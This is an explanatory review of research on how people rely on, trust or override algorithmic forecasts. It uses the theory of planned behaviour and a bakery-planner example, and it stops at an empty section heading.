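# Perceived control, understandability and human override of algorithmic advice

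## What do control, understanding, override and reliance mean, and how are they measured?

Many companies forecast their sales with a statistical model and let an employee change the result. Suppose a planner at a bakery chain is deciding how many trays of rolls to send to a shop on Saturday. She would send 60 based on her experience. The model's forecast, computed from past sales, is 80. She can send 80, stay at 60 or pick something in between.

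The 80 is algorithmic advice, which is any prediction, score or recommendation from a statistical model or AI system that a person may accept, adjust or reject. The planner overrides the advice if she has the authority to send a different number and does so. Moving the number part of the way, to 70 for example, is a partial override, or adjustment.

What she should do depends on whether people or algorithms forecast better, and on average algorithms do. In 2000, Grove and colleagues pooled 136 studies of predictions about human health and behaviour and found that algorithms outperformed human forecasters by 10% on average, as Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey recount in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). The evidence for business is weaker. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, a later paper by the same researchers, cites a survey of 240 firms. Many of the firms used no algorithm for forecasting, and those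 that did made fewer errors. Firms that invest in forecasting may also be better run in other ways, so it's hard to know how much of the difference is due to the algorithms.

### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude, the planner's willingness to depend on the model when she can't be sure it is right. Researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire, for instance by asking people to rate their confidence in a model from 1 to 5. Reliance is behaviour, in this case how far the number of trays follows the forecast, so researchers have to look at decisions to measure it.

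A person's trust in a model can differ from their reliance on it. The planner may think little of the model but still send the 80 rolls it forecasts, because she has forty shops to supply before noon. A colleague who thinks highly of the same model may still lower every forecast because he is accountable for unsold rolls. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of how researchers measure trust and reliance, describes similar cases: a person may have to rely on a system she distrusts, or may trust one without examining its advice because it tends to agree with her.

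Neither measure shows whether the planner did well. A third term, appropriate reliance, means following advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Someone who accepts wrong advice over-relies, and someone who rejects right advice under-relies. Psychologists call over-reliance automation bias when evidence against the advice was available.

Appropriate reliance is hard to measure, partly because people can be accurate without judging the advice they receive. A clerk who accepts everything from a model that is right 90% of the time will also be right 90% of the time, without showing any ability to tell good advice from bad. Raees and Papangelis favour a definition that excludes the clerk, because it requires people to distinguish correct from incorrect advice and act on the difference. Few experiments meet that standard. From 729 search results, the two reviewers kept 22 studies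 with an objective measure of appropriate reliance, and found no agreement among them on what to compute. In 20 of the 22, the participants were novices, so this evidence has little bearing on a planner with ten years of experience.

### Control and understanding

Perceived control is a person's belief that she can influence the algorithm's output or the final decision. That belief might come from two kinds of control. Outcome control is power over the output or the decision that follows from it, as when the planner changes the algorithm's 80 to 70. Process control is power over how the output is produced. For example, she might choose which past weeks go into the calculation, or pick one of two models, but then have to accept the resulting number.

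People can have more or less control over a decision than they believe. A planner may think her corrections to a forecast reach the shops when a later step in the software resets them, or she may be allowed to correct the forecast and not know it. A questionnaire measures only how much control she believes she has, so measuring her effective control requires checking what happens to the decision after she intervenes.

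Perceived behavioural control is different from perceived control over an algorithm's output. The term comes from the theory of planned behaviour, a psychological account of how people come to act, and here it means the belief that one is able to use the algorithm and that the choice to use it is one's own. A planner who can switch the algorithm's forecast on or off at will, but can't change the forecast itself, may score high on perceived behavioural control and low on perceived control over the output.

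Understanding can also be perceived or actual. Perceived understanding is how well people believe they understand how the algorithm reaches its output, and a rating scale is enough to measure it. Measuring actual understanding requires a test. A researcher could ask the planner how the forecast would change if the shop had sold twice as much last Saturday, then run the model and compare. The difference matters for overrides because if she wrongly believes that the model accounts for the weather, she will leave the forecast alone on the hot weekends when she has information that the model lacks.

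### Two experimental designs

Much of the laboratory work on reliance uses one of two designs. In the all-or-nothing design, people choose once between their own forecasts and a model's. The standard example is the first study by Dietvorst and colleagues, in which 361 participants played business school admissions officers. They predicted real former students' percentile ranks among their classmates from application data such as test scores and essay quality. A statistical model used the same data.

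In the first stage, one group made 15 forecasts and saw how far off they were. A second group saw the model's forecasts and errors, a third did both, and a control group skipped the stage. Before forecasting ten more students, each participant chose whether the model's estimates or their own would count for all ten. They earned a dollar for each counted forecast within five percentiles of the truth. The measure of reliance is the share of participants who chose the model.

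The judge-advisor design, which Sniezek and Buckley introduced in 1995, works differently. A person (the "judge") makes an estimate, sees advice and then gives a final estimate, which may or may not have moved. Researchers summarise the movement as the weight of advice, or WOA:

WOA = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a planner first estimates 60, sees a forecast of 80 and changes her estimate to 70, the weight is (70 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.5, because she moved halfway to the advice. The weight would be 0 if she had stayed at 60 and 1 if she had adopted the forecast.

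The formula does not handle every case well. If her first estimate is already 80, the denominator is zero and the weight is undefined, so cases of initial agreement contribute nothing. If she reacts against the advice and lowers her estimate to 55, the weight is −0.25. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) followed earlier research in setting negative values to 0 and values above 1 to 1, so a person who moves away from the advice gets the same score as one who ignores it.

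A high weight of advice isn't good in itself. Suppose the planner makes the same first estimate and sees the same forecast on two Saturdays, and sends 70 trays each time. Her weight of advice is 0.5 on both days. She could have sold 82 trays on the first Saturday but only 58 on the second, when the street was closed for roadworks. She missed by 12 both times, but she should have followed the model on the first Saturday and kept to her own estimate on the second.

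Over many decisions one can at least ask what average weight would serve her best. If her errors and the model's are unrelated and neither tends to guess high or low, the weight that minimises her expected squared error is

best weight = s² / (s² + m²)

where s is the typical size (standard deviation) of her own errors and m that of the model's. With equal errors it comes to 0.5, the usual benchmark for advice from a randomly chosen peer. Logg and colleagues note that people typically move only 30–35% of the way, and lose accuracy by it. If the model's errors are half the size of hers, the best weight rises to 0.8, and it goes higher still if the two tend to err in the same direction, which is likely when both work from the same figures. With a bad model it falls towards zero. So a weight of 0.45 means little until one knows how good the advice was.

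The two designs also differ in how much control they give the person. Someone who wants to give the model 60% of the weight can do so in the judge-advisor design, but the all-or-nothing choice makes them use either the model's forecasts or their own, and if they choose the model, they can't override it later. People may therefore refuse the model because they have a low opinion of it or because they dislike handing over the decision, which is one reason later experiments let people modify the forecasts.

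### Aversion and appreciation

Algorithm aversion is a preference for human judgment over an algorithm that performs as well or better. In the admissions task, the model's forecasts correlated 0.53 with the students' actual results, against 0.16 for the participants' forecasts. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people who had seen how the model performed were still less likely to bet on it than people who had not.

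Across the five studies, 83% of the participants who watched both forecasters saw the model do better, yet as a group they were still among the least likely to choose it. The finding is a little weaker when only those who saw the model do better are counted. Among them, the drop in choosing the model holds up in three of the four studies that allow the comparison. In the fourth, where participants ranked US states by their number of airline passengers, the drop was not statistically significant (p = 0.11).

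Participants seem to have gone wrong by lowering their estimates of the model's accuracy but not of their own. In the first study, the control group, which had seen nothing, thought the model would land within five percentiles 47% of the time. People who had watched only the model estimated 28%, so experience had brought their estimate closer to the true figure, which was about 18% judging by the bonuses. But the same people thought they would hit the target themselves 33% of the time, when the true figure was about 14%.

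Most participants who reported equal confidence in the model and the human still chose to bet on the human, so trust alone did not explain reliance.

Loss of control may partly explain why participants avoided the model. In the last study they chose between the model's forecasts and a stranger's, so they had no say over the forecasts either way, yet seeing the model err still made them less likely to choose it. Reluctance to give up one's own judgment therefore can't be the only cause. But people did bet on the model more often when the alternative was a stranger's forecasts than when it was their own. Dietvorst and colleagues read this as a hint that aversion is stronger in people whom the algorithm threatens to replace, though they warn against comparing separate experiments.

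Four years later Logg and colleagues reported the opposite tendency, which they called algorithm appreciation, in which people gave advice more weight because it came from an algorithm. In their first experiment, 202 participants guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received the advice "163 pounds" and guessed again. Half read that the advice came from an algorithm, and half that it was the average guess of earlier participants. Both descriptions were true because the algorithm only averaged those guesses. The weight of advice was 0.45 with the algorithm label and 0.30 with the human one, a difference of 0.42 standard deviations (d). The person weighed 164 pounds, so in this case relying more on the advice led to better estimates.

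Giving people identical advice labelled as coming from either a human or an algorithm isolates the effect of the source better than asking them to choose between their own judgment and a model's. People discount nearly all advice, including advice from humans, so a low weight on an algorithm's forecast may only reflect a high opinion of their own judgment. Comparing responses to the two labels removes this general tendency from the result.

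The two papers contradict each other less than their titles suggest. In the control groups of the earlier studies, where nobody had seen the model err, participants picked the model more often than the human. Logg and colleagues point this out and fairly object that later writers cite *Algorithm Aversion* as proof that people generally distrust algorithms, when it is about how people react after seeing an algorithm err. The preference for algorithmic advice that Logg and colleagues found shrank when people chose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Experienced forecasters also gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did, which made the forecasters less accurate.

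*AI aversion or appreciation* (2025) is a meta-analysis of 442 effect sizes from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. It finds that people on average prefer AI to humans (d = 0.27) when they see the AI as more capable at the task and see no need to tailor the decision to an individual case. If either condition fails, they prefer the human, and by a wider margin (d = −0.50). A sales forecast would seem to meet both conditions, at least until the planner sees the model miss badly and no longer considers it more capable than a human.

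These averages combine very uneven results. The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation* reports an 80% prediction interval of −0.14 to 0.67, even in the favourable conditions and with eight outliers removed. About four out of five new studies should fall in that range, which includes mild aversion. Appreciation was also stronger when researchers measured attitudes than when they measured behaviour, which is another reason not to use trust questionnaires to predict what people will do.

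A meta-analysis of this kind shows when people turn away from algorithms and leaves open most of the reasons. The fullest list of those is older. Burton, Stein and Jensen (2020), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithm Aversion in Augmented Decision Making*, sorted the explanations in 61 articles published between 1950 and 2018 into five themes. Kang (2022), in *Algorithm Aversion and Self-driving Cars*, gives the five causes that go with them:

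- false expectations of what the algorithm can do
- lack of control over the decision
- lack of incentives to use the algorithm
- a clash between the algorithm and the person's intuition
- conflicting ideas of what makes a decision rational

The list groups causes that other researchers had proposed, and a cause's position doesn't show how strong its effect is. Kang also relays the review's suggestion that people can get the sense of control they need either by understanding the algorithm well enough or by being able to modify it. If so, explaining a forecast to the planner and letting her change it may partly substitute for each other.

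## How does the theory of planned behaviour explain the use of algorithmic advice?

A list of causes isn't enough to predict what a person will do when the causes conflict. Suppose the planner at the bakery chain thinks the model forecasts better than she does but isn't sure she can work the software. To predict whether she will use it, we need a rule for combining the two beliefs, and the theory of planned behaviour provides one. The psychologist Icek Ajzen developed the theory in the 1980s, and researchers have since applied it to behaviour as different as dental check-ups and internet banking, according to an overview from Newcastle University.

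### From beliefs to behaviour

Ajzen built on the theory of reasoned action, which he had developed with Martin Fishbein. In that theory, people do what they intend to do, and their intention depends on how they feel about the behaviour and what they think others expect of them. This leaves out people who want to do something and are encouraged to do it, but can't. For example, the planner might want to use the model and have a manager who wants it too, but not know how to start the program. Ajzen added control to cover such cases.

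Applying the theory begins with naming the behaviour. Here it could be "using the model's forecast for Saturday's orders". The planner holds three kinds of beliefs about it:

- Behavioural beliefs concern what will follow if she does it. She may expect fewer unsold rolls, but also less of the ringing round the shops that she enjoys. Together these beliefs form her attitude, which is her favourable or unfavourable evaluation of using the forecast.
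- Normative beliefs concern what other people expect. Her manager may want her to use the model while the shop staff would rather she asked them. These beliefs form the subjective norm, the social pressure she perceives.
- Control beliefs concern what would help or hinder her, such as training, time and a working login. These form her perceived behavioural control, or PBC.

Attitude, norm and perceived behavioural control (PBC) shape a person's intention, which Ajzen (1991), in *Theory of planned behavior*, treats as a sign of how hard the person is willing to try. The planner carries out her intention to the extent that she has actual control. If the login fails on Friday night, she will order without the model, even if she firmly intended to use it.

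Researchers can seldom measure actual control, so most use perceived behavioural control (PBC) instead. Hagger, Cheung and colleagues (2022) point out in *Perceived Behavioral Control Moderating Effects in the Theory of Planned Behavior* that this assumes people judge their control fairly accurately. A planner who has never run the program but is certain she can will have high PBC, yet she may not manage it.

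### Adding or multiplying

In the usual version of the theory, the three influences add up:

I = w1·A + w2·SN + w3·PBC

I is the intention, A the attitude and SN the subjective norm. Researchers measure all of them with rating scales, often from 1 to 7, and estimate the weights w1, w2 and w3 by regression. The weights differ from one behaviour to another, so a large weight for attitude in one study does not imply a large weight in a study of another behaviour.

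Oddly, the sum implies that if PBC has a positive weight, people who become surer that they can do something will intend more strongly to do it, even if they see no point in it. The planner, for example, is sure that she could send every shop 60 trays, but this gives her no reason to do so.

Ajzen's first version, from 1985, avoided the problem. PBC had no effect of its own there and instead determined how strongly attitude and norm affected the intention, a role that psychologists call moderation. Most researchers who looked for moderation found only direct effects, and in 1991 Ajzen treated PBC as a third term in the sum. He has since returned to the earlier idea. La Barbera and Ajzen (2020), in *Control Interactions in the Theory of Planned Behavior*, added two products to the formula:

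I = w1·A + w2·SN + w3·PBC + w4·(A × PBC) + w5·(SN × PBC)

A one-point improvement in attitude now changes intention by w1 + w4·PBC, so if w4 is positive, attitude affects intention more in people who feel more in control. La Barbera and Ajzen tested this by asking 402 people in Italy about voting for European integration. They measured PBC from its average, and estimated w1 at 0.22 and w4 at 0.10. Among people one standard deviation above the average in PBC, each extra point of attitude was associated with 0.35 of a point more intention. Among people one standard deviation below, the figure was 0.09, too small to distinguish from zero.

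The weight w5 was negative, so people who felt less in control gave more weight to what others thought. This result held in a second study, on food waste, but the moderation of attitude did not. Hagger and colleagues, including Ajzen, also found no moderation of attitude on average across 39 datasets on health behaviour, but they did find that people with high PBC were more likely to act on their intentions.

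### Capability and controllability

Perceived behavioural control (PBC) combines capability, the belief that one can perform a behaviour, with controllability, the belief that doing it is up to oneself. In the sample questions in the University of Pennsylvania's *Measuring Constructs*, people rate how confident they are that they could do something and how easy it would be, and separately whether the decision is theirs or depends on factors beyond their control. In *Evidence that perceived behavioural control is a multidimensional construct*, Trafimow, Sheeran and colleagues ran four studies to test whether PBC is two variables, perceived difficulty and perceived control.

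Averaging the two can hide which one is low. An experienced planner may find the forecasting program easy to use, but head office may decide on which days she can use it. A new colleague may be free to use it whenever he likes but not know how it works. Both could get the same middling PBC score, although he needs training and she needs permission to use the program on other days.

Understanding an algorithm affects capability. If the planner believes she knows what goes into the forecast, she will be more confident that she can enter a promotion in the right field or notice that last week's sales are missing. How much understanding she needs depends on the behaviour. She needs none to copy the model's 80 onto an order form, but a good deal to use the forecast and correct it for whatever it leaves out.

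A user's perceived behavioural control (PBC) over using an algorithmic forecast depends on how well they think they understand it, so an explanation that makes the forecast feel clear could strengthen their intention to use it without helping them use it well.

Ajzen wrote in 2002, as Newcastle University's overview notes, that perceived behavioural control (PBC) is control over performing a behaviour, and he distinguished it from control over the outcome. If the behaviour is using the model, the size of the order is an outcome, so the power to override it should not be treated as controllability.

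The effect of an override on controllability therefore depends on the kind of override. If the company made the planner send whatever the model forecast, using the model would not be up to her, so the right to reject a forecast raises controllability. The right to change 80 to 70 once she has decided to use the model may instead improve her attitude, which depends on what she believes using the model will be like. She may find the model more attractive because she expects better orders or dislikes having a program set them.

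A person's reported perceived behavioural control (PBC) depends on how the researcher defines the behaviour. The standard guidelines, which Hagger and colleagues describe, require every question to match the behaviour in its action, target, context and time. If the questions are about "starting from the model's forecast and correcting it where I see fit", correcting the forecast is part of the behaviour, and a planner whose software locks the number will rightly report low PBC. Researchers can reasonably include or exclude correction, but the questionnaire and the measure of behaviour must use the same definition. Otherwise, a study may attribute to PBC an effect that came from the freedom to adjust, or miss that effect entirely.

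### Ertel's two causes of algorithm aversion

In *Three Essays on Effects of Predictive Analytics on Planning and Decision-Making*, a management accounting dissertation at TU Dortmund, Ertel (2025) applies the theory to a choice between two behaviours, relying on human judgment (one's own or another person's) and relying on algorithmic judgment. Ertel defines algorithm aversion as a stronger intention to rely on human judgment than on algorithmic judgment.

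Because an intention is a state of mind, the definition fits both experimental designs. An averse person chooses the human forecast in the all-or-nothing design and gives human judgment too much weight in the judge-advisor design. By this definition, someone who relies heavily on an algorithm is still averse if they would rely even more on comparable advice from a human specialist. Taken literally, the definition also covers a planner who sensibly prefers her own estimate to a bad model's, so it needs the usual condition that the algorithm performs at least as well as the human.

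The person's attitude towards each kind of judgment and their PBC over relying on each together determine the intention. Ertel gives the example of a management accountant who forecasts sales by interviewing colleagues and now receives a data analytics tool. The accountant enjoys the interviews and has long practice in them, but doesn't know how well the tool performs and knows only the basics of using it. Attitude and PBC both favour the interviews, so the accountant will probably continue with them.

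Attitude and perceived behavioural control (PBC) conflict when the planner rates the algorithm above her own judgment but doubts that she can use it. Ertel gives no figures, so the ones below are invented, with attitude and PBC on scales from 0 to 1.

| Option | Attitude | PBC | Attitude × PBC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her own judgment | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.54 |
| The algorithm | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| The algorithm, after training | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 |

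Before the training, she refuses the algorithm even though she rates it higher. Afterwards she narrowly prefers it, although it is no more accurate and her attitude to it hasn't changed. Telling her how accurate it is would not have changed her choice, because even with a perfect attitude of 1.0, the algorithm would score only 0.50 as long as her perceived behavioural control (PBC) stayed at 0.5.

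Her choice can also change even if the algorithm stays the same. If she loses her contacts in the shops and her PBC over her own forecasting drops to 0.6, her own judgment scores 0.36 and the untrained planner picks the algorithm. Jung and Seiter (2021), whom Ertel cites, report a similar effect. People under time pressure, which lowers their confidence in their own ability, were less likely to show algorithm aversion.

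Ertel states a separate condition for each of his two causes. Aversion comes from attitudes when

attitude(human) / attitude(algorithm) > PBC(algorithm) / PBC(human)

and from PBC when

PBC(human) / PBC(algorithm) > attitude(algorithm) / attitude(human)

But if all the values are positive, both inequalities reduce to the same condition, that attitude × PBC is larger for the human, so they can't tell the causes apart. Checking which ratio is above 1 can. The planner's attitude ratio is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75, which favours the algorithm, and her PBC ratio is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, which favours her, so her aversion comes from PBC. For the accountant, both ratios are above 1, and the formula doesn't show how much each factor contributes.

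Ertel uses the theory to explain why some participants in experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues chose their own forecasts over an algorithm's, even though they thought the algorithm was more likely to make a perfect prediction. He suggests that they may have had high perceived behavioural control (PBC) over their own forecasts, since in about half of the studies students were predicting how other students would do. He proposes repeating the experiment with a direct measure of PBC.

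This explanation seems doubtful. Using the model in those experiments required no skill, because participants only had to say whose forecasts should count. PBC over using the model should therefore have been close to its maximum, and PBC over making one's own forecasts couldn't have been much higher. Attitude is a better candidate. It covers more than expected accuracy, and a person may want to make a forecast themselves because they enjoy it or feel that it's their job.

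### Testing the framework

In Ertel's framework, PBC can cause aversion only because people discount each attitude by its own PBC before they compare the two. If the planner compared her attitudes first, 0.6 for her own judgment and 0.8 for the algorithm, the algorithm would lead by 0.2. Multiplying that lead by a degree of control could shrink it but could not reverse it.

A good deal therefore depends on the order, and Ertel acknowledges that no peer-reviewed publication has settled it. He argues for his order with a thought experiment about someone who would enjoy forecasting by hand but lacks the skill. Forecasting by hand isn't a real option for this person, so their fondness for it should hardly count when they compare it with the algorithm. That is convincing when a person can't do something at all, but it doesn't follow that someone who is half sure of their ability will count their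 attitude at half its value.

The finding by Hagger and colleagues is another reason to doubt the multiplication, although they studied health behaviour and results varied a lot between studies. The planner's refusal doesn't depend on multiplying, however. If attitude and PBC are added with equal weights, her own judgment scores 1.5 and the algorithm 1.3, so she still refuses the tool she rates higher. Training raises the algorithm's score to 1.5, equal to that of her own judgment, and slightly more training would change her choice.

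The exact ratios are harder to defend, because they depend on where the scale begins. If we add 1 to both attitude scores, so that the scale runs from 1 to 2, then after training her own judgment scores 1.6 × 0.9 = 1.44 and the algorithm 1.8 × 0.7 = 1.26. She is averse again, though only the numbering has changed. Attitude ratings have no natural zero, so anyone who wants to test the inequalities must first justify one. The additive version avoids this problem, because a constant added to both attitudes cancels out.

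Ertel also uses PBC more broadly than Ajzen does. He searched the Scopus database for papers on algorithm aversion, found 123, kept the 68 empirical ones that dealt with organisations and sorted their findings by cause. Under PBC he lists people's doubts that an algorithm can learn from its errors, decide fairly or do creative work. PBC is about what the person can do, so doubts about the algorithm's abilities fall outside it. A planner who thinks the model never learns will expect poor forecasts from it, which is a reason for a worse attitude towards using it.

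The same thing happens in a variation on the accountant example, where the accountant comes to suspect that the colleagues he interviews know little about future sales. Ertel treats this as a loss of PBC over human judgment, but the accountant can still interview people as well as before and only no longer expects to learn much from them.

Once those findings are counted under attitude, there is much less evidence that PBC is a separate cause. The remaining evidence comes mainly from results on people's confidence in their own ability, such as the time-pressure experiment and studies that found aversion only above some level of expertise or self-confidence. Ertel places the experiments with modifiable forecasts under attitude, arguing that taking part in the decision makes people feel more important. This classification is consistent with Ajzen's distinction between performing a behaviour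 and controlling its outcome.

Ertel leaves subjective norms out of the framework because researchers disagree about how PBC moderates them, but his own review contains evidence that they matter. Aversion is more likely in organisations with a culture of relying on human judgment, and physicians can gain in reputation by not consulting a computerised diagnostic aid. If La Barbera and Ajzen are right that people with little control rely more on what others think, norms matter most for people who are new to an algorithm. Ertel also cites older research in which norms affected the use of computer systems only while people were adopting them. The planner with a PBC of 0.5 might well start using the model because her manager expects it, but the framework doesn't include that influence.

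The last assumption to question is that aversion is conscious. Other researchers describe it as a bias that people may be unaware of. Ertel disputes this by citing interviews, especially those that Commerford and colleagues (2024) held with 17 auditors about an AI decision aid. The auditors accepted that the aid was probably more accurate than a human specialist, but they doubted that it could follow a client's reasoning and wanted to know how it arrived at its advice.

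The auditors had sensible reasons, but those reasons may not explain what they did, because people can't report an influence they haven't noticed. Even in Ajzen's theory, as Hagger and colleagues describe it, people deliberate less about routine decisions than about new and important ones. A planner who supplies forty shops every morning is unlikely to weigh up her attitudes for each one.

In the first experiment by Logg and colleagues, each participant saw only one label, so the weight of advice could differ between labels even if no participant preferred one source to the other. This makes such experiments hard to relate to Ertel's definition, which is about one person's intentions.

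### Other theories of technology use

Research on why people adopt computer systems is much older than research on algorithm aversion, and some of it draws on the theory of reasoned action, which the theory of planned behaviour extends. One example is the technology acceptance model, which Fred Davis developed in the 1980s. Its main factors are perceived usefulness (the belief that a system will improve one's work) and perceived ease of use. In 2003 Venkatesh and colleagues merged this and other models into the Unified Theory of Acceptance and Use of Technology (UTAUT). In UTAUT, the major influences on use include how much people expect a system to improve their performance, how much effort they expect it to take, and "facilitating conditions", which are similar to PBC in their role.

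Ertel objects that these models can't explain why some people refuse an algorithm they expect to improve their results. That goes a little too far, because a model that includes ease of use can explain quite well why the planner refuses software she finds useful but difficult.

The predictions differ more clearly when the human alternative changes. In UTAUT, researchers measure expected performance and effort relative to how people do the task now, but they measure facilitating conditions for the new system alone. When the planner loses her contacts in the shops, Ertel's framework predicts a shift to the algorithm because her PBC over her own forecasting has fallen. UTAUT predicts a shift only to the extent that she now expects a larger performance gain from the model, or less effort.

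Models also differ in where they draw the line between attitude and PBC. According to Newcastle University's overview, Taylor and Todd broke the theory of planned behaviour down into more specific beliefs in 1995 to apply it to computer use. They placed ease of use under attitude, along with usefulness and compatibility with the person's values and needs. PBC covered confidence in one's own ability and resources such as time and money. Ajzen, however, had defined PBC as the perceived ease or difficulty of a behaviour. When a planner ticks "the software is easy to use", her answer may therefore count towards attitude in one study and PBC in another. It's worth checking where the researchers put that question before accepting that attitude matters more than PBC, or the reverse.

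The theory of technology dominance comes from accounting. Arnold and Sutton proposed it in 1998 on the basis of existing studies of how auditors and similar professionals use decision aids. In its model of reliance, four things determine how far people follow an aid:

- their experience with the task
- the complexity of the task
- their familiarity with the aid
- how well the aid fits their way of thinking

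Some findings on algorithm aversion match the theory of planned behaviour. Experienced people rely on algorithms less, and people rely more on a good algorithm once they are used to it. Sutton and colleagues (2023) conclude that research on algorithm aversion is largely "old wine in new bottles".

Ertel replies that Arnold and Sutton's theory of technology dominance concerns how much a person relies on an aid, while algorithm aversion concerns whether they would rely more on a human. The theory could explain how much weight people gave the algorithm in the experiment by Logg and colleagues. It does not explain why others gave human advice less weight, because it treats the aid as a replacement for a colleague and does not compare the two.

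Experts would make a good test of the two theories. The theory of technology dominance predicts that an experienced auditor will rely less on an aid than a beginner does. Ertel expects general computer skills to matter as well, with aversion strongest among specialists who know their field well but are uneasy with computers. These specialists may also be less familiar with the aid, so a plain survey could support both theories at once. It would be better to compare equally experienced auditors who are all new to the same tool but differ in computer skills. Ertel's framework predicts that their aversion will differ, while Arnold and Sutton's four factors predict a difference only if the skilled auditors also find that the tool fits their way of thinking.

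## How well does the theory of planned behaviour predict what people do?

The theory of planned behaviour says that attitude, subjective norm and perceived behavioural control (PBC) predict what people intend to do, and that intention and PBC predict what they then do. Researchers can test these two predictions separately, and the theory predicts intention better than behaviour.

### Intention and behaviour

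Armitage and Conner (2001), in *Efficacy of the Theory of Planned Behaviour*, pooled 185 tests of the theory published by the end of 1997. On average, attitude, norm and PBC accounted for 39% of the variance in intention (the differences between people in how strongly they intended to act). Intention and PBC accounted for 27% of the variance in behaviour.

The 27% figure slightly overstates how well the theory predicts behaviour, because most of the studies of behaviour asked participants what they had done. The figure was 31% in the 44 tests that relied on self-reports, and 20% in the 19 tests where researchers observed the behaviour or took it from records. Armitage and Conner mention a study of tax evasion by Hessing, Elffers and Weigel, in which attitudes and norms correlated with what taxpayers said they had done but not with the official documents.

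Suppose the bakery chain wants to predict how often each of its planners will use the sales forecast. Compared with guessing the average for everyone, using a questionnaire that explained 20% of the variance would reduce its typical error to √(1 − 0.20) = 0.89 of its original size, or by about 11%. Psychologists count 20% of variance explained as a medium to large effect. The questionnaire may help the company compare groups of planners, but it is little help in predicting what any one planner will do.

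In a 2011 review of 237 tests on health behaviour, McEachan and colleagues found a similar figure, 19.3%. The theory predicted behaviour less well when researchers followed people for longer, when participants weren't students and when behaviour was measured objectively. All three conditions apply to a company that wants to know what its planners will do over the coming year and can measure their behaviour from the software's logs.

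The wording of the question about intention matters too. Attitude, norm and PBC explained 54% of the variance in desires ("I want to do this"), against 32% for intentions proper ("I intend to do this"). But desires predicted behaviour less well. Together with PBC they explained 22% of the variance in behaviour, while intentions and PBC explained 33%. Only three tests measured both desires and behaviour, so the exact figures are uncertain. Still, a researcher who asks people what they would like to do may get answers that the theory explains well but that are worse at predicting what people will do.

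### Does PBC add anything to attitude?

PBC is worth including in the theory only if it improves prediction beyond what attitude and norm achieve. In the tests that Armitage and Conner pooled, it explained a further 6 percentage points of the variance in intention. Adding PBC to intention explained a further 2 points of the variance in behaviour. The 2-point figure somewhat understates PBC's importance, because PBC also affects behaviour through intention.

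Nearly all of this seems to come from people's confidence in their ability, which added 7 points to the prediction of intention. Controllability, the belief that the behaviour is up to oneself, added only 1 point, and less than 1 to the prediction of behaviour. So a company might increase planners' use of a forecast more by teaching them to work the software than by assuring them that they are free to ignore it. This inference is weak, because the controllability figures come from a handful of tests and people who decide whether to exercise don't usually have an employer who can order them to.

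There is much less evidence on systems that give advice. Ertel describes a 2018 survey by Vargas and colleagues on the adoption of analytics in human resources, in which confidence with technology, confidence with numbers, attitude and social influence all mattered. General self-confidence made no significant difference in an earlier analysis by Vargas, which fits the theory's requirement that every question be about the behaviour itself.

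Clinicians' confidence, measured as perceived behavioural control (PBC), also predicted their intentions in *Evidence summaries (decision boxes) to prepare clinicians for shared decision-making with patients*. The clinicians received short summaries of the options on topics such as prostate cancer testing, then rated their intention to use what they had learned with their next suitable patient. Each extra point of PBC was associated with 0.5 points more intention, compared with 0.4 for attitude and 0.2 for social norm. Attitude would still explain more of the differences in intention if clinicians varied widely in attitude but hardly at all in PBC. The summaries also described options rather than giving a recommendation that clinicians could override.

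Computerised clinical guidelines are closer to algorithmic advice. In *Critical factors influencing physicians' intention to use computerized clinical practice guidelines*, attitude had the largest effect on intention (0.451), followed by organisational support (0.285), perceived usefulness (0.219) and social influence (0.213). The model explained 68.6% of the variance in intention. It drew on the technology acceptance model and did not include PBC as such. The closest factor was organisational support, which helped predict intention in addition to attitude, but this does not show whether physicians' own sense of control did too. The outcome in both surveys was intention.

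Pal, Chua and Banerjee (2025), in *When algorithms and human experts contradict, whom do users follow?*, studied 804 people who had some interest or experience in the stock market. Participants imagined using an investment website that showed two recommendations for a share side by side, one to buy and the other to sell. One recommendation came from an AI algorithm and the other from a group of analysts. Participants rated their intention to follow each recommendation from 1 to 7, and then answered questions about their attitudes and their willingness to take risks.

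Pal and colleagues split the sample near the median attitude towards algorithms. The more favourable group averaged 4.71 on intention to follow the algorithm and the less favourable group 2.98, a difference that accounted for about 21% of the variance. Attitude towards human experts also predicted intention to follow the analysts' recommendation, though less strongly (4.42 against 2.99, about 11%). Splitting people into two groups ignores differences within each group. The correlation between attitude towards algorithms and intention to follow one was 0.69, which corresponds to 48% of the variance.

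The experiment did not measure PBC. It did measure confidence in one's own investing skills as a control variable, and because the paper gives the correlations, one can work out what that confidence adds to attitude. With two predictors, the standardised weight of confidence is

weight = (r(C,I) − r(A,I) × r(A,C)) / (1 − r(A,C)²)

where C is confidence, A attitude and I intention. For the algorithm this gives (0.35 − 0.69 × 0.50) / (1 − 0.50²), or 0.007. For the analysts it gives (0.40 − 0.51 × 0.34) / (1 − 0.34²), or 0.26. People who felt sure of their investing skills were keener on the algorithm, but only because they also had a better attitude towards algorithms. With the analysts, confidence added something of its own, about 6 percentage points of variance.

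This is weak evidence against PBC, because skill at choosing shares is different from the ability to follow a recommendation, and anyone can press "buy" when a website recommends it. A proper test would need a tool that some people find hard to use.

A bigger problem with the experiment is that the intention scores may not measure intention alone. Nobody could follow both the algorithm and the analysts, since one recommended buying and the other selling, yet people who were keener to follow one also tended to be keener to follow the other (a correlation of 0.37). The ratings may partly reflect a general willingness to take advice, or a tendency to tick high numbers. One of the intention items, "I would like to follow the call based on algorithmic recommendation", also reads more like a desire than an intention in Armitage and Conner's sense.

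The same problem makes the most surprising result hard to interpret. Intention to follow the algorithm was highest among people who thought well of both the algorithm and human experts (4.80). One might expect a high opinion of experts to lower that intention, particularly under Ertel's framework, in which aversion depends on how the two compare. The interaction behind this result explained only about 1% of the variance, and it was not significant at the usual threshold when the researchers controlled only for education and investing confidence (p = 0.06). A forced choice between buying and selling would have been more informative.

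Willingness to take financial risks had a clearer effect. Among people who liked algorithms, risk-takers were more inclined than cautious people to follow the advice (4.98 against 4.24). Among people who disliked algorithms, risk-takers were less inclined to follow it (2.74 against 3.09). Attitude therefore made more difference among risk-takers, which a model with only attitude, norm and perceived behavioural control would not show.

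### Transparency and automation

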